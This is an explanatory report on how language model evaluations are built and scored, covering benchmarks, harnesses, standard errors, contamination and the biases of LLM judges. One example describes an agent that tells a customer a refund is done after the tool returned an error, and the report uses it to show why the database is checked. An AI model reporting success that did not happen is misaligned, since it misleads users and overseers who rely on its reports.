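# The parts of a language model evaluation framework, and how they differ for models, prompts and agents

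## What an evaluation consists of, and what changes between a model, a prompt and an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An evaluation is a test of a model or of a product built on one. The evaluator supplies an input, collects the output and scores it by a rule. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, public institutes evaluate them for dangerous abilities, and software companies evaluate their own chatbots when they change them. An evaluation framework is the set of parts these tests share: the test cases, the software that runs them, the scoring, the resulting numbers and the report.

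An evaluation may test a model, a prompt or an agent. A prompt is the text a model receives. A developer usually writes part of it, the system prompt, in advance, and the model receives this part before any user message. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can look something up, change a file or a database, see the result and decide what to do next.

Suppose an online shop refunds goods within 30 days of delivery and lets its support staff refund up to $100 without asking a manager. In a model evaluation, the evaluator asks several models questions about this policy and counts the right answers. In a prompt evaluation, one model answers the same 200 customer messages under each of two system prompts, and the evaluator compares the replies. In an agent evaluation, an agent handles a customer's request in a test copy of the shop's database, and the evaluator checks the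 database for the refund.

| Part | Model evaluation | Prompt evaluation | Agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | choose between models | choose between instructions | learn whether the system does the job |
| Dataset (the test cases) | questions with correct answers | customer messages with criteria | requests with starting and expected end states |
| Evaluation harness (the software that runs the test) | sends questions, collects answers | sends each message under both prompts | sets up, runs and records each attempt |
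| Thing under test | the model | the system prompt | model and surrounding software together |
| Held fixed | prompt and settings | model and settings | tasks, starting state and limits |
| Environment | none | none | a fresh test database |
| What the grader examines | the answer | the reply | the database and the record of steps |
| Metric | share of correct answers | pass rate for each prompt | pass rate over repeated attempts |
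| Report names | model version and prompt | both prompts and the model version | model, software, tools, environment and budget |

### The parts, in the order in which a run uses them

The purpose comes first, because the other choices depend on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and then define the construct, meaning the ability or behaviour they want to measure. An evaluation has construct validity if it measures that construct and not something else. This is easy to get wrong, even in a test about a refund policy. If a question gives a delivery date and today's date, a model can fail it by misreading the policy or by miscounting the days. For such cases, the guide recommends measuring the components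 separately, or at least keeping one from affecting the measurement of the other.

A dataset is a collection of tasks, and each task is one test case with an input and criteria for success. The input for a model is text. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) includes the task specification, the tool interfaces and the environment's starting state in an agent's input. A refund task for an agent therefore needs a customer's message, a set of tools, and a database containing the order, its price and its delivery date.

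Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) gives the fullest advice on writing tasks for agents. Two experts independently judging the same attempt should reach the same verdict, and the task description should make clear everything that will be checked. An agent should not fail for omitting a confirmation email that nobody told it to send. The dataset also needs cases in which the right action is to do nothing, because if all 200 customers are entitled to refunds, an agent that refunds everybody gets a perfect score.

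The evaluation harness is the software that runs the tasks, records what happens, calls the graders and adds up the results. Many writers also use "harness" for the software that makes a model an agent by supplying tools, managing the model's input at each step and determining when to stop. Anthropic calls this software an agent harness or scaffold, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls it the harness. This report calls it the scaffold. In the refund test, the scaffold passes the model's refund command to the database, while the evaluation harness restores the database before each attempt and counts the passes.

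The evaluator must also decide where the thing under test ends. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, call this line the candidate boundary. Competing candidates may differ in anything inside the boundary, but everything outside it must be the same or closely matched, unless the evaluator varies it on purpose and says so beforehand. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a gap in scores comes from the candidates or from a difference outside the boundary.

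A grader scores one attempt at a task, and can be code, a person or another language model, called a judge. Code suits facts that a program can look up, such as whether a $60 refund exists. To grade the tone of a reply, the evaluator needs a person or a judge working from a rubric, a written list of criteria. One task can have several graders, so the evaluator has to specify how to combine their verdicts. Anthropic describes requiring every grader to pass the attempt, requiring a weighted sum of their scores to reach a threshold, and mixing the two. Under a weighted sum, the refund agent could pass by writing a warm, clear message even if the refund never arrived.

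A metric is a number computed from many grades. The most common is the pass rate, the share of attempts that pass, which equals accuracy for questions with one right answer. Whether one number is enough depends on the evaluation's purpose. A shop that worries more about paying out wrongly than about refusing wrongly would want to count the two errors separately, since the failures behind an overall pass rate of 80 percent could be any mix of the two.

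The last part is the report, which has to state what the evaluator tested along with the score. "The model scored 80 percent" is incomplete without the model's version, the prompt, the settings, the dataset and the grading rule. A report on an agent also has to include the scaffold, the tools and the budget of time or computation.

### What stays fixed at each level

A model evaluation should change only the model. Every model gets the same questions, policy text and instructions, and the same grader marks the answers. Other conditions can differ even when the prompts are identical. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's content filter may reject a request before the model generates anything, and that a metric based only on answers will record this as the model's failure. Identical models can also produce different outputs under different serving software. An evaluator who cannot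 match these conditions should at least log them.

A common prompt may suit one model better than another. The International Network therefore says that scoring should always be the same for all candidates, but that how uniform the prompts should be depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A common prompt is right for a team that already has a prompt and wants to choose a model for it. An evaluator who wants to know the most that each model can do has to search for the instructions that bring out its best performance, and the resulting scores then compare pairs of model and prompt.

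A prompt evaluation changes the prompt and keeps the model the same. Suppose prompt A contains the refund policy and an instruction to be polite, and prompt B adds a sentence telling the model to admit when the policy does not cover a case. The 200 messages, the model version, the settings and the graders are the same in both runs. If the replies under prompt B contain fewer invented rules, by more than chance would explain, the added sentence is the likely reason. Invented rules are a realistic concern. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives a fabricated refund policy as its example of hallucination in a customer-service chatbot. The finding may not hold for another model, so a shop that switches to a newer one should run both prompts again before relying on it.

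An agent evaluation scores a language model and its scaffold together. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as the language model alone, which has no memory between calls and cannot act by itself. The scaffold provides memory and a means of acting, and the model and scaffold together make up the agent.

This leaves open whether a comparison of two agents is about their models or about the complete systems. Zhu and colleagues imagine two models with scores of 62 and 58 on the same agent test. If both ran in the same scaffold, the gap is evidence about the models within that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold that its developers had tuned for it, the gap is evidence about the two complete systems, and the lower-scoring system may well contain the better model. They compare this to motor racing, where an engine on a test bench and a car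 on a track both give valid measurements, but a faster lap does not prove a better engine. Both designs are valid. A shared scaffold suits a company choosing a model for its existing agent, and separately tuned scaffolds suit a company choosing which agent to deploy. Scaffolds can change an agent's score a good deal, so a reader who does not know which comparison was made can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

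When evaluators compare models, the prompt is one of the test conditions, but when they compare complete agents, it is part of the agent, like the tools and the memory. An evaluator who edits an agent's prompt is therefore testing a different agent.

A system that can take actions can make new kinds of error. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* follows a retail support system as it grows from a single model call into an agent. Once the system has tools, its evaluation also checks whether the model picks the right tool and passes it the right data. A model that explains the refund policy perfectly can still refund order 1043 when the customer wrote 1034, and questions about the policy won't reveal that error.

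### The transcript and the outcome

Anthropic's vocabulary is useful for describing what happens in an agent evaluation. Each attempt at a task is a trial. The transcript is the complete record of a trial: messages, tool calls, tool results and any reasoning that the model wrote down along the way. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. (Anthropic also uses "trajectory" for the record. In what follows, the trajectory is the sequence of steps itself and the transcript is the stored record of it.)

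In one example trial, a customer writes that a $60 blender arrived broken twelve days after she ordered it. The agent checks her identity, finds the order, reads the policy and calls the refund tool. The payment service times out and the tool returns an error, but the agent writes, "your refund is done." A grader that reads only this last message will pass the trial. The transcript contains the error, and the outcome is that the database has no refund in it. Anthropic makes the same point with an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

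So the main check in such a task is a query to the database. It catches the missing refund, a refund of the wrong amount, such as $600, and a refund on another customer's order. It would miss an agent that skipped the identity check but made the right refund. Only the transcript would show that the agent would have paid anyone who knew the order number. The query also misses a milder failure, in which the agent makes the refund but never tells the customer, who writes in again the next day.

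Anthropic's example of a refund task combines several graders for this reason. Code checks the end state, where the support ticket must be resolved and the refund processed. Code also checks that the tool calls include an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A judge then uses a rubric to assess whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had retrieved. Anthropic offers this combination to show what is possible, not as a standard set. It also warns against prescribing an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer had not thought of. Testing for the identity check is still justified because the shop requires one whatever route the agent takes to the refund.

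An outcome is informative only if the evaluator knows the environment's starting state. If the refund from one trial is still in the database when the next trial of the same task begins, an agent will pass without issuing a refund, whether it does nothing or notices the old refund and correctly declines to pay twice. Each trial therefore needs a clean copy of the environment, isolated from the shop's live systems so that no real money moves.

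### The standard error of a pass rate

Say that prompt A passes on 160 of the 200 customer messages, a pass rate of 0.8. Another 200 messages from the same customers would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks it is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

The formula follows from treating each grade as a 1 or a 0. A grade that is 1 with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent grades divides the variance by *n*. Taking the square root gives the standard error, in the same units as the pass rate. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 200, this is √(0.16/200), or about 0.028 (2.8 percentage points). An approximate 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 74.5 to 85.5 percent.

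That is a wide range for a test that may have taken weeks to assemble. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, so 800 messages would bring it down to 1.4 points. With 50 tasks the standard error is 5.7 points, and with 20 it is nearly 9. Anthropic nevertheless recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks early in an agent's development, reasoning that changes at that stage tend to have large effects. This is reasonable for telling a score of 40 percent from one of 80 percent, but it is too few tasks to tell 80 from 83.

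The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the wider set of cases that the evaluator cares about. If the shop collected all 200 messages in the week after Christmas, the standard error describes how the pass rate would vary across other samples of messages from that week, but not across messages from July. It also doesn't account for grading mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes one bad reply in ten, a larger sample won't lower that error rate.

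Agent evaluations often repeat each task because an agent may succeed in one trial and fail in the next. Trials of the same task tend to have similar results, so treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. For example, five trials on each of 200 tasks produce 1,000 grades. If 160 tasks pass every time and 40 fail every time, putting *n* = 1,000 into the formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The correct figure is still 2.8 points, because the extra trials add no information about other tasks. Real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. A shared fault in the environment, such as too little memory on the test machine, pushes them towards the extreme because it makes many trials fail together.

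## Fixed datasets, automatic metrics and shared test software for models (to 2022)

Until about 2022, researchers mostly compared language models by their accuracy on benchmarks, which are public datasets that many groups share. They assumed that two laboratories testing the same model on the same benchmark would get about the same score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes the benchmark suites of the time as collections of datasets, each with a standard way of posing the questions and one main metric, usually accuracy.

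A typical example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In one anatomy question, the model must choose whether the body's ability to maintain its normal state is called anabolism, catabolism, tolerance or homeostasis.

Multiple choice was popular because a few lines of code can grade a choice among four fixed options, while free text is hard to grade. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this difficulty the Key Problem. A model can express one idea in many wordings, and the best tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models themselves. Expert graders are expensive. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a model's text shares with a reference text, so they penalise good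 answers that use different words.

### Scoring by probability and scoring by generation

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so an evaluator can score a question without letting the model write anything. The evaluation harness appends an option to the question, runs the model over the combined text, and reads off the probability of each token in the option, given everything before it. For an option *y* with *m* tokens and a question *x*, the log-probability is the sum

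log P(*y* | *x*) = log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁).

Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. The harness repeats the calculation for every option and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer.

Each extra token usually adds another negative log-probability, so the plain sum favours short options. Suppose one option has two tokens and a log-probability of −4, and another has five tokens and a log-probability of −6. The two-token option wins, since the model is about seven times as likely to write it. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens (normalising for length) gives −2.0 and −1.2, so the five-token option wins. If the five-token option is correct, the model is marked right only when the sums are normalised, even though its probabilities are the same.

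*Multiple choice normalization*, a note from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes two more rules. The evaluator can divide the option's log-probability by its length in bytes, or subtract the log-probability it has without the question. The table extends the example with made-up values for both rules.

| Scoring rule | Two-token option | Five-token option | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
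| Sum of log-probabilities | −4 | −6 | two-token |
| Sum divided by tokens | −2.0 | −1.2 | five-token |
| Sum divided by bytes (10 and 20) | −0.40 | −0.30 | five-token |
| Sum minus log-probability without the question (−9 and −8) | 5 | 2 | two-token |

In the last row, the five-token option could be a stock phrase like "none of the above", which is fairly likely after almost any question, so this particular question raises its probability less.

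None of these rules is obviously right. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-3 in 2020, it divided by the number of tokens for most datasets but used subtraction for three, and EleutherAI notes that OpenAI's only stated reason was better performance. EleutherAI's software reports the plain sum and the per-byte score. It leaves out the per-token score because models split text into tokens differently, so two models that give every text the same probability could get different scores.

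An evaluator can avoid the length problem by listing the options in the prompt, labelled A to D, and comparing only the probabilities of the four letters. Some older models could not answer questions in this format. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model from EleutherAI, on the school science questions of ARC-Easy. It scored 72.4 percent when they compared the probabilities of the options' texts and 26.5 percent, about the same as guessing, when they compared those of the letters. Liang and colleagues found a similar drop for Meta's OPT-175B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 79.1 percent with each option in a separate prompt to 30.2 percent with all the options in one. The second set-up also included five worked examples, while the first had none, but examples usually help, so the format is the more likely cause of the drop.

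In generation scoring, the model writes a reply and code extracts the answer from it, usually with a search pattern. Suppose a model replies to the anatomy question with "A body does this by homeostasis, so D." If the pattern takes the first free-standing capital letter from A to D, it will extract the "A" in "A body", and the code will mark a correct reply wrong. Biderman and colleagues warn that such patterns favour models that write in the expected format. Without the extraction code or the replies, a reader can't tell whether a model answered incorrectly or only used an unexpected format.

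Generation is closer to how people use chatbots. It is also the only option for many commercial models, because their providers hide or restrict token probabilities. Probability scoring remains useful for weak models and for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. A base model may rank the right option first but be unable to write a usable answer.

### EleutherAI's harness and Stanford's HELM

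Two teams writing their own code for the same benchmark were unlikely to make all of these choices the same way. EleutherAI's researchers often failed to reproduce published scores, and they built the lm-evaluation-harness so that they and others could stop rewriting each benchmark from scratch. Its first archived release, *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation*, dates from September 2021. The harness is still in use, and Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues published version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* in May 2026.

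In this software, each benchmark has a configuration file that names the data, the prompt template, the options to score and the metric. Models connect through an interface with three kinds of request: the log-probability of a given text after a given prompt, the log-probability of whole documents, and newly generated text. Any connected model can run on any benchmark in the library if it supports the right kind of request. Switching ARC-Easy from scoring option texts to scoring letters means changing about two lines. The software also reports a standard error by default, which few papers did at the time.

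Someone still has to choose the default prompt and scoring rule for each benchmark. EleutherAI uses the procedure that people who train models agree on, if there is one, and otherwise follows the benchmark's official code. Biderman and colleagues argue that developers are hard to influence, and that because many of them do not release the models behind their published scores, outsiders have to copy their methods to get comparable numbers. They also acknowledge that the harness is meant to make measurements consistent whether or not a benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

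Stanford's HELM (Liang et al.) dealt more with what to measure. It describes every evaluation run by a scenario, an adaptation and a metric. The scenario is the use case, such as answering anatomy questions, and is represented by a dataset. The adaptation is the procedure that gets a general model to do the task, which in HELM means a prompt, normally with five worked examples. Separating these parts makes it clear that a score belongs to a model under a particular adaptation, and that changing the prompt format can change the score even if the model and questions stay the same.

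HELM had 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric, or 87.5 percent. They ran 30 models on 42 scenarios, counting the more specialised ones. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9 percent of the core scenarios, even with results pooled from different papers, and some prominent models had no dataset in common. HELM raised the figure to 96.0 percent and tested every model under the same conditions. The evaluation cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

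The additional metrics revealed weaknesses that accuracy alone did not show. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a reading comprehension test, at 72.6 percent. Its score fell to 38.9 percent on the robustness metric, which takes the worst result over several altered versions of each input, such as versions with typing errors. Calibration measures how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Answers given a probability of 70 percent, for example, should be right about 70 percent of the time. The more accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, both multiple-choice tests. These models are now obsolete, but a single accuracy figure would not show such differences in newer models either.

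Evaluators could test every model under the same conditions, but they still had to decide which conditions were fair. Liang and colleagues found that the best way to present multiple-choice options differed between models, even on the same scenario.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

In June 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the test software. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the code of MMLU's creators at Berkeley. Hugging Face ran both versions, along with HELM's, on the same models.

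| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023 method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B led Falcon 40B by several points under the other two programs, but it scored 15 points lower in the harness and fell behind Falcon. Sampling error cannot explain this, because all three programs used the same questions.

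The prompts differed slightly (the harness, for example, left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices"), but the scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and ignored all other tokens. HELM let the model generate its most probable next token and checked whether it was the correct letter. If the most probable token was "Zygote" and the correct letter came second, the original code gave a point and HELM did not. The harness compared the log-probabilities of the four options, each written as its letter followed by its full text. GPT-NeoX scored close to chance when it had to pick a letter but did better under the harness's method, which was consistent with its results on ARC-Easy.

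Hugging Face did not find a best method. Comparing only the probabilities of the four letters may help weaker models too much, because it rules out every other output. EleutherAI later changed its harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face reran the leaderboard, so even "MMLU on the EleutherAI harness" is ambiguous without a version number.

This episode did the most to show that a benchmark's name and an accuracy figure are not enough to compare two models. Biderman and colleagues now advise against copying scores from other papers unless the code is known to be identical. They also say that if letter scoring had been the standard from the start, GPT-NeoX would have looked almost worthless, and EleutherAI might have spent months looking for a nonexistent fault in the Pile, the dataset it had trained the model on.

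Shared test software did not make all published scores comparable, because developers were free not to use it. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* noted that a Google Gemini model scored 71.8 percent on MMLU in Google's paper but 65.22 percent in an outside test, both with five worked examples. Model papers often gave too little detail about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test. Developers could also tailor their models to the shared software. Biderman and colleagues report that some trained their models to match the leaderboard's format, down to the separator characters in a particular version of the harness.

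### Contamination and saturation

A reproducible score can still be misleading if the test items were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on text from the web, where public benchmarks are also published. A model may then repeat a memorised answer, and a grader that checks only the answer will pass it. Outsiders can rarely rule this out, since many developers do not disclose their training data. Liang and colleagues published what evidence they had of contamination in the 30 models they evaluated and acknowledged that their understanding of the problem was limited. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models deliberately trained on the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM.

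A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its ceiling that it can hardly distinguish them. In 2024 Hugging Face replaced the datasets on its leaderboard. Its announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, explained that models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and that some newer models showed signs of contamination. Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, an interview with the leaderboard's lead maintainer, suggested that scores on MMLU and the programming test HumanEval naturally plateau at about 90 percent, and that higher scores are a sign of possible memorisation. Errors in the answer key lower the real ceiling. If 5 percent of the key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 95 percent, and a model that scores 99 percent has probably learned the mistakes.

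Small datasets make saturation worse. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a one-point lead is a difference of fewer than two problems. At a pass rate of 90 percent, the standard error is √(0.09/164), or 2.3 points.

Evaluators can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but they will have to replace that one too as models improve, and a new public dataset can also leak into training data. The alternative is to keep the test items private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites data providers to contribute original datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task to perform on it. Developers can volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on the same data with the same metrics.

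NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far, all with text and images as input and text as output. The test on controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices, has 641 items and uses mean squared error. The test on human genome variants has 10,000 items and uses average error rate. The test on recognising public safety events has 3,000 items and uses a detection cost function, a weighted count of missed events and false alarms. At launch, NIST had results from a single example model. It hopes to reach hundreds of tests and plans to publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

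With a private dataset, outsiders cannot look for errors in the answer key or rescore the replies, so they have to rely on the evaluator to do it. Hugging Face could explain the MMLU discrepancy because the questions and all three programs were public. A dataset also stays private only if developers never see the items, which is hard to guarantee when a model runs on its developer's own servers. Even if they never do, the test covers only particular tasks, and NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that, with so few datasets, nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

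## Language models as judges of free text (from 2023)

The chatbots that reached a mass audience from late 2022 write whole paragraphs, so evaluators could no longer avoid the difficulty of grading free text. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) compared seven automatic metrics with human ratings of translations, summaries and answers to questions. BLEU's scores correlated weakly with the ratings, and sometimes negatively. chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words, did much better. But like BLEU, it needs a reference text, and there is none for a request such as writing a blog post about a trip to Hawaii.

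Multiple-choice benchmarks avoided the problem but missed much of what users liked about chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) put an MMLU question about central bank bond purchases to LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. They then asked for three examples of how such purchases affect daily life. LLaMA repeated that the money supply would increase, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. LLaMA scored 47.0 percent on MMLU and Vicuna 52.1 percent, but when GPT-4 graded their answers to open questions out of 10, they scored 2.61 and 6.39.

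### What a judge sees and what it returns

A judge's prompt contains the task, the answer and instructions for grading, usually with a rubric. If the question has a right answer, the prompt may include a reference answer too. (Judges that read an agent's whole trajectory bring further problems. The judges here see one reply, or a few replies to the same message.)

In single-answer grading, the judge gives a reply a score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one or declares a tie. In rubric-based evaluation, it gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of several criteria, such as "states the amount of the refund" and "does not invent a delivery date", and code adds up the verdicts.

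Pairwise comparison can separate two replies that would have received the same score, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and ten models already make 45. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks for chat models, avoid this by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. Scoring each reply on its own takes less computation, but the scores depend heavily on the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that average scores on the same benchmark differed by about two points out of 10 between judges. Yes-or-no criteria don't need a scale or a second reply, and they show which requirement a reply failed, but they take a lot of work to write. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

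### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng and colleagues made language model judges standard by showing that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The human opinions came from two sources, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and each has a follow-up. For example, a model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, giving about 3,000 votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors typed any message, saw replies from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them.

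"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen graders, such as GPT-4 and a person, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On first-turn MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

Those figures leave out ties, which made up about a third of the votes. With ties included, agreement falls to 66 percent between GPT-4 and people and 63 percent between two people, where guessing would give 33 percent. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70 percent when they were closely matched to nearly 100 percent when one was far better. The result therefore supports using a judge to tell a good chatbot from a bad one more strongly than it supports ranking two good ones,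 which is what most leaderboards do.

### Biases and their remedies

The same study found that judges favour replies for reasons unrelated to quality, including position. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, so that the two answers were about equally good, and each judge saw them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24 percent, because it usually chose whichever answer came first. Evaluators can correct for this by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice, but this doubles the number of judgements. Putting the answers in random order needs only one judgement per comparison, and the bias balances out over many tasks, though any single verdict may still be due to position.

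Newer judges vary widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them in *Reliability without Validity*, showing each pair of answers in both orders. A judge without position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of half, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was off by 19 points. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test. Repeating a test in the same order cannot reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdicts each time.

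Judges can also favor longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time. AlpacaEval corrects for length by fitting a regression to the verdicts and estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Ayyagari notes that this changes the overall win rate but not the individual verdicts.

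Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, and suggest that length matters much less than it used to. But they used one grading prompt and ordinary answers, and did not lengthen an answer while keeping its content the same. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which long medical answers still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions. An evaluator can test a judge for length bias by padding a few replies and grading them again.

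A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because its answers may be better. In 2023 GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether this was bias. Ansari and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing how several judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight models showed the effect. Hiding the names therefore does not remove the preference, which was slightly weaker in a separate run that showed them.

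Judges favor their own answers even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that code can check, such as "no commas", so they knew which verdicts were wrong. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it if they had written it. Judges also favored models from their own family, and the preference was strongest in pairwise comparison. On HealthBench, where the reference was a majority vote of five judges, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The practical remedy is to choose a judge from a different family than any model under test, such as a non-Claude judge if the shop's chatbot runs on a Claude model.

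Judges also accept wrong answers to questions they can solve themselves. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple maths questions in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, it still accepted them in 6, often by copying the mistake from the answer it was judging. Giving it a reference answer that it had worked out separately cut the number to 3.

### Newer judges on tests of judges

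*JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer rather than the one people prefer. In the original study, a GPT-4o judge scored 56.6 percent overall, not far above guessing. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on JudgeBench and MT-Bench in spring 2026, with their own prompts. The table shows how often six of the judges matched the labels, excluding ties.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench (people's preferences) | JudgeBench (correct answers) |
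|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

In two years the best judges became very good at recognising correct answers, although contamination may account for some of the gain, since JudgeBench has been public since 2024. Their agreement with people's preferences hardly changed, probably because people agree with each other only about 81 percent of the time. A judge can also be good at one of these skills and poor at the other. By Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement explained below, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge's rank on a public test is therefore a poor guide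 to how well it will judge a shop's refund messages.

### Checking a judge against people

To find out, the shop can have people grade a sample of its own replies, run the judge on the same sample and compare the verdicts. The percentage of verdicts that match is misleading when most replies pass. If people pass 180 of 200 replies, a judge that passes every reply agrees with them 90 percent of the time but misses all 20 bad replies.

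Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes replies, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. A judge that passes 170 of the 180 good replies and 10 of the 20 bad ones also agrees with people 90 percent of the time. But this judge and the people each pass 90 percent of replies, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

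Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa as the main figure, and they found it 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge on MT-Bench. Correcting for chance agreement cannot explain all of that gap. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.51 with 84.9 percent agreement. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out and their kappa appears to include.

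Kappa can also be low because the human labels are noisy. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten judge set-ups with visitors' votes on strong, closely matched models, and found kappas of only 0.08 to 0.17. When the researchers relabelled 200 comparisons themselves, their kappa was just 0.2. Before attributing a low kappa to the judge, an evaluator should have two people grade the same replies and measure how well they agree.

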